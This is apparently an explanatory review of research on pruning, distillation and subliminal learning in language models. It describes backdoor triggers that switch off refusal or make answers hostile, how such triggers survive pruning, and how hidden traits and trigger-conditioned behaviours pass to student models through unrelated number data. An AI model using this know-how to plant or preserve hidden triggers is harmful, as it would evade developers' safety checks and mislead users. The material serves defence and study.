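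Developers can protect the components behind refusal or make refusal less dependent on them. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* describes a method that spares these components when it detects a hostile prompt. At 30% pruning, it achieved refusal rates up to 50% higher than a similar method without this protection. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, instead fine-tuned models to rely less on a few components, which made the models' refusals more robust to targeted pruning and to many hostile prompts.

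Whether a pruned model starts refusing requests again depends on the data used to retrain it. Before pruning, the Qwen model studied by Dhoka and colleagues refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples made it overcautious again, while retraining without safety examples left it refusing 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The competition equations would predict this, since a feature's growth rate depends on the current data.

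Pruning can also target harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), alignment training made the weights behind harmful answers more compact, so deleting them did less damage to other abilities. The researchers then disabled refusal in the pruned models to check whether it explained the drop in harmful answers. Llama and the versions of OLMo trained on preferences or by reinforcement learning still gave fewer harmful answers. The drop did not last in Mistral or in an OLMo model with only supervised fine-tuning, so pruning had left much of their ability to produce harmful answers intact.

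### Can pruning remove an implanted trigger?

Pruning as a defence against implanted triggers is based on the idea that the neurons behind a trigger are inactive on ordinary inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger could still find and delete them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with five pruning methods. They expected triggered behaviours to disappear before general ability because they thought those behaviours depended on fewer components.

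This was partly true of triggers that stop a model from refusing. Removing half of the attention heads cut the trigger's success rate from about 21% to 10%, leaving 48% of its effect, and removing half of the processing layers between them cut it to 7%, leaving 33%. The models kept about 75% of their score on a general test, but only about 58% after subtracting the score expected from guessing, so the defence was less selective than it appears from the raw scores.

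The same amount of pruning cut the success rate of triggers that make a model's answers hostile in tone from 46% to about 26%. The triggers kept 57% of their effect, almost exactly the same share as the models kept of their general ability. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the weights, the models did no better than guessing on the general test, but the rate of hostile answers rose to between 61% and 81%. Another language model judged the tone, and it may have misread garbled text as hostile.

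Superposition probably explains such failures, because a trigger feature can share neurons with ordinary features. In spiking neural networks, a trigger survived pruning because it had formed in neurons that also did normal work, according to *Temporal Poisoning* (2026). *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model that generates molecules. After 30% of its neurons were pruned and it was retrained, the trigger still worked 54% of the time, and the share of valid molecules fell to 86%.

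The best criterion also depends on the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which criterion to use. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing attention heads to remove. A method based on gradients worked best against triggers that depend on sentence structure, while two others, both more elaborate, did better against triggers that depend on writing style.

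### Distillation into a new network

Distilling a teacher into a network with random weights should lose any behaviour that is dormant in the teacher, because the new network learns only from the teacher's outputs. Similarly, a population founded by a few individuals inherits only the traits they carry.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialised model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages. Both came to match them almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, while the randomly initialised model was about as slow as the control.

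The two students had nearly identical outputs, so the difference must come from what remained inside them. This is strong evidence that imitation can leave a behaviour dormant in an existing network without passing it to a new one. The same happened in models that had learned arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division.

In practice, developers don't have a model that never saw the unwanted data to distill from, so Lee and colleagues used three existing unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability in a model, then distilled that model into a new network. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The weakest result came from a teacher that still got 6.8% of the unwanted arithmetic right and had lost much of its ability to add and subtract. Distillation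 passes on any unwanted ability the teacher still shows, as well as the damage unlearning did to its other abilities.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing the copy by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α) × (teacher's weights) + αβ × (random noise)

where α sets the amount of damage and β the amount of noise. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

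Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. This fits the competition equations. If a feature's strength is the product of two weights, shrinking all weights to 40% of their size reduces every feature to 16% of its strength. Distillation then restores only the features that help the student match the teacher's outputs. A dormant feature stays weak but does not disappear, which is consistent with the partial protection at moderate values of α.

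The benefit was less clear when Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its general test score fell by 4.9% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its pre-training.

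Desired behaviours can disappear in the same way if the training text seldom elicits them. Von Rad and colleagues found that two distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% and 86% of its safety score, while the pruned version had lost none of it. The distilled versions may have scored lower because general text contains few requests that a model should refuse. Both started from parts of the teacher instead of random weights, so pruning could also have contributed.

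### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an exception to the rule that students learn only expressed behaviours, and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the result. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt. After training, it names that animal as its favourite more often than a control trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher.

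A short calculation suggests why a shared origin matters. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's w + d, where d is small. On any training data, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student minimizes the squared difference, one step of training changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The component of this change along d is proportional to |Jd|², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait transfers, and the calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from unrelated weights.

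Subliminal learning is therefore compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues. A student with random weights has to learn its features from scratch, but a copy of the teacher's base model already contains most of the teacher's mechanisms, and a small change to its weights can activate them.

Most tests find that traits do not transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits did transfer between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics. Such data may carry more of the trait's ordinary meaning than numbers do.

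The effect also varies when the teacher and student share an origin. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it in Qwen, more weakly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral. When the target was one politician, Qwen's rate of naming him rose from 0.06% to 78%. But when its teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen became less likely to name that animal. Filtering the data more carefully might not help, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's. The signal seems to lie in a few places where teachers with different traits would produce different continuations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that excluding these places from training mostly removed the effect.

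More complex behaviours can transfer too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next symbol, which contain more information than the text alone. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. A behaviour with a rare trigger can pass to a student even if it never appears in the training data.

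Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained on number sequences that its predecessor generated. All of the original teachers' answers mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then declined by about 10% of its value per generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. Two of the three teachers were chosen because they produced many usable number sequences, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner.

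When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the opening instruction used throughout training, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls. But on every test prompt, its activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the teachers' preference for owls. Adding a similar shift to the untrained base model made it mention owls even without the system prompt. Testing only the tenth-generation model's outputs without the system prompt would therefore have missed the remaining preference.

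*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the effect is robust. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. In one Qwen experiment, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 22.0% after training at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The experiments with French answers and with owls also used LoRA, so they don't show that traits would pass through distillation that trains the whole network.

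Traits can also influence one another as they transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Early training shifted many related preferences together, and later training separated them. Training on several opposed traits could sharpen this separation, so how one trait transfers may depend on which others the data carry.

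Each repaired copy that Lee and colleagues used started as a damaged version of its teacher, so it falls between a new network and one that shares the teacher's origin. Imitation could pull such a copy back towards the teacher's weights, including those behind the suppressed ability. This might be another reason why lightly damaged copies relearned faster, but Lee and colleagues did not separate it from the effect of machinery that survived the damage.
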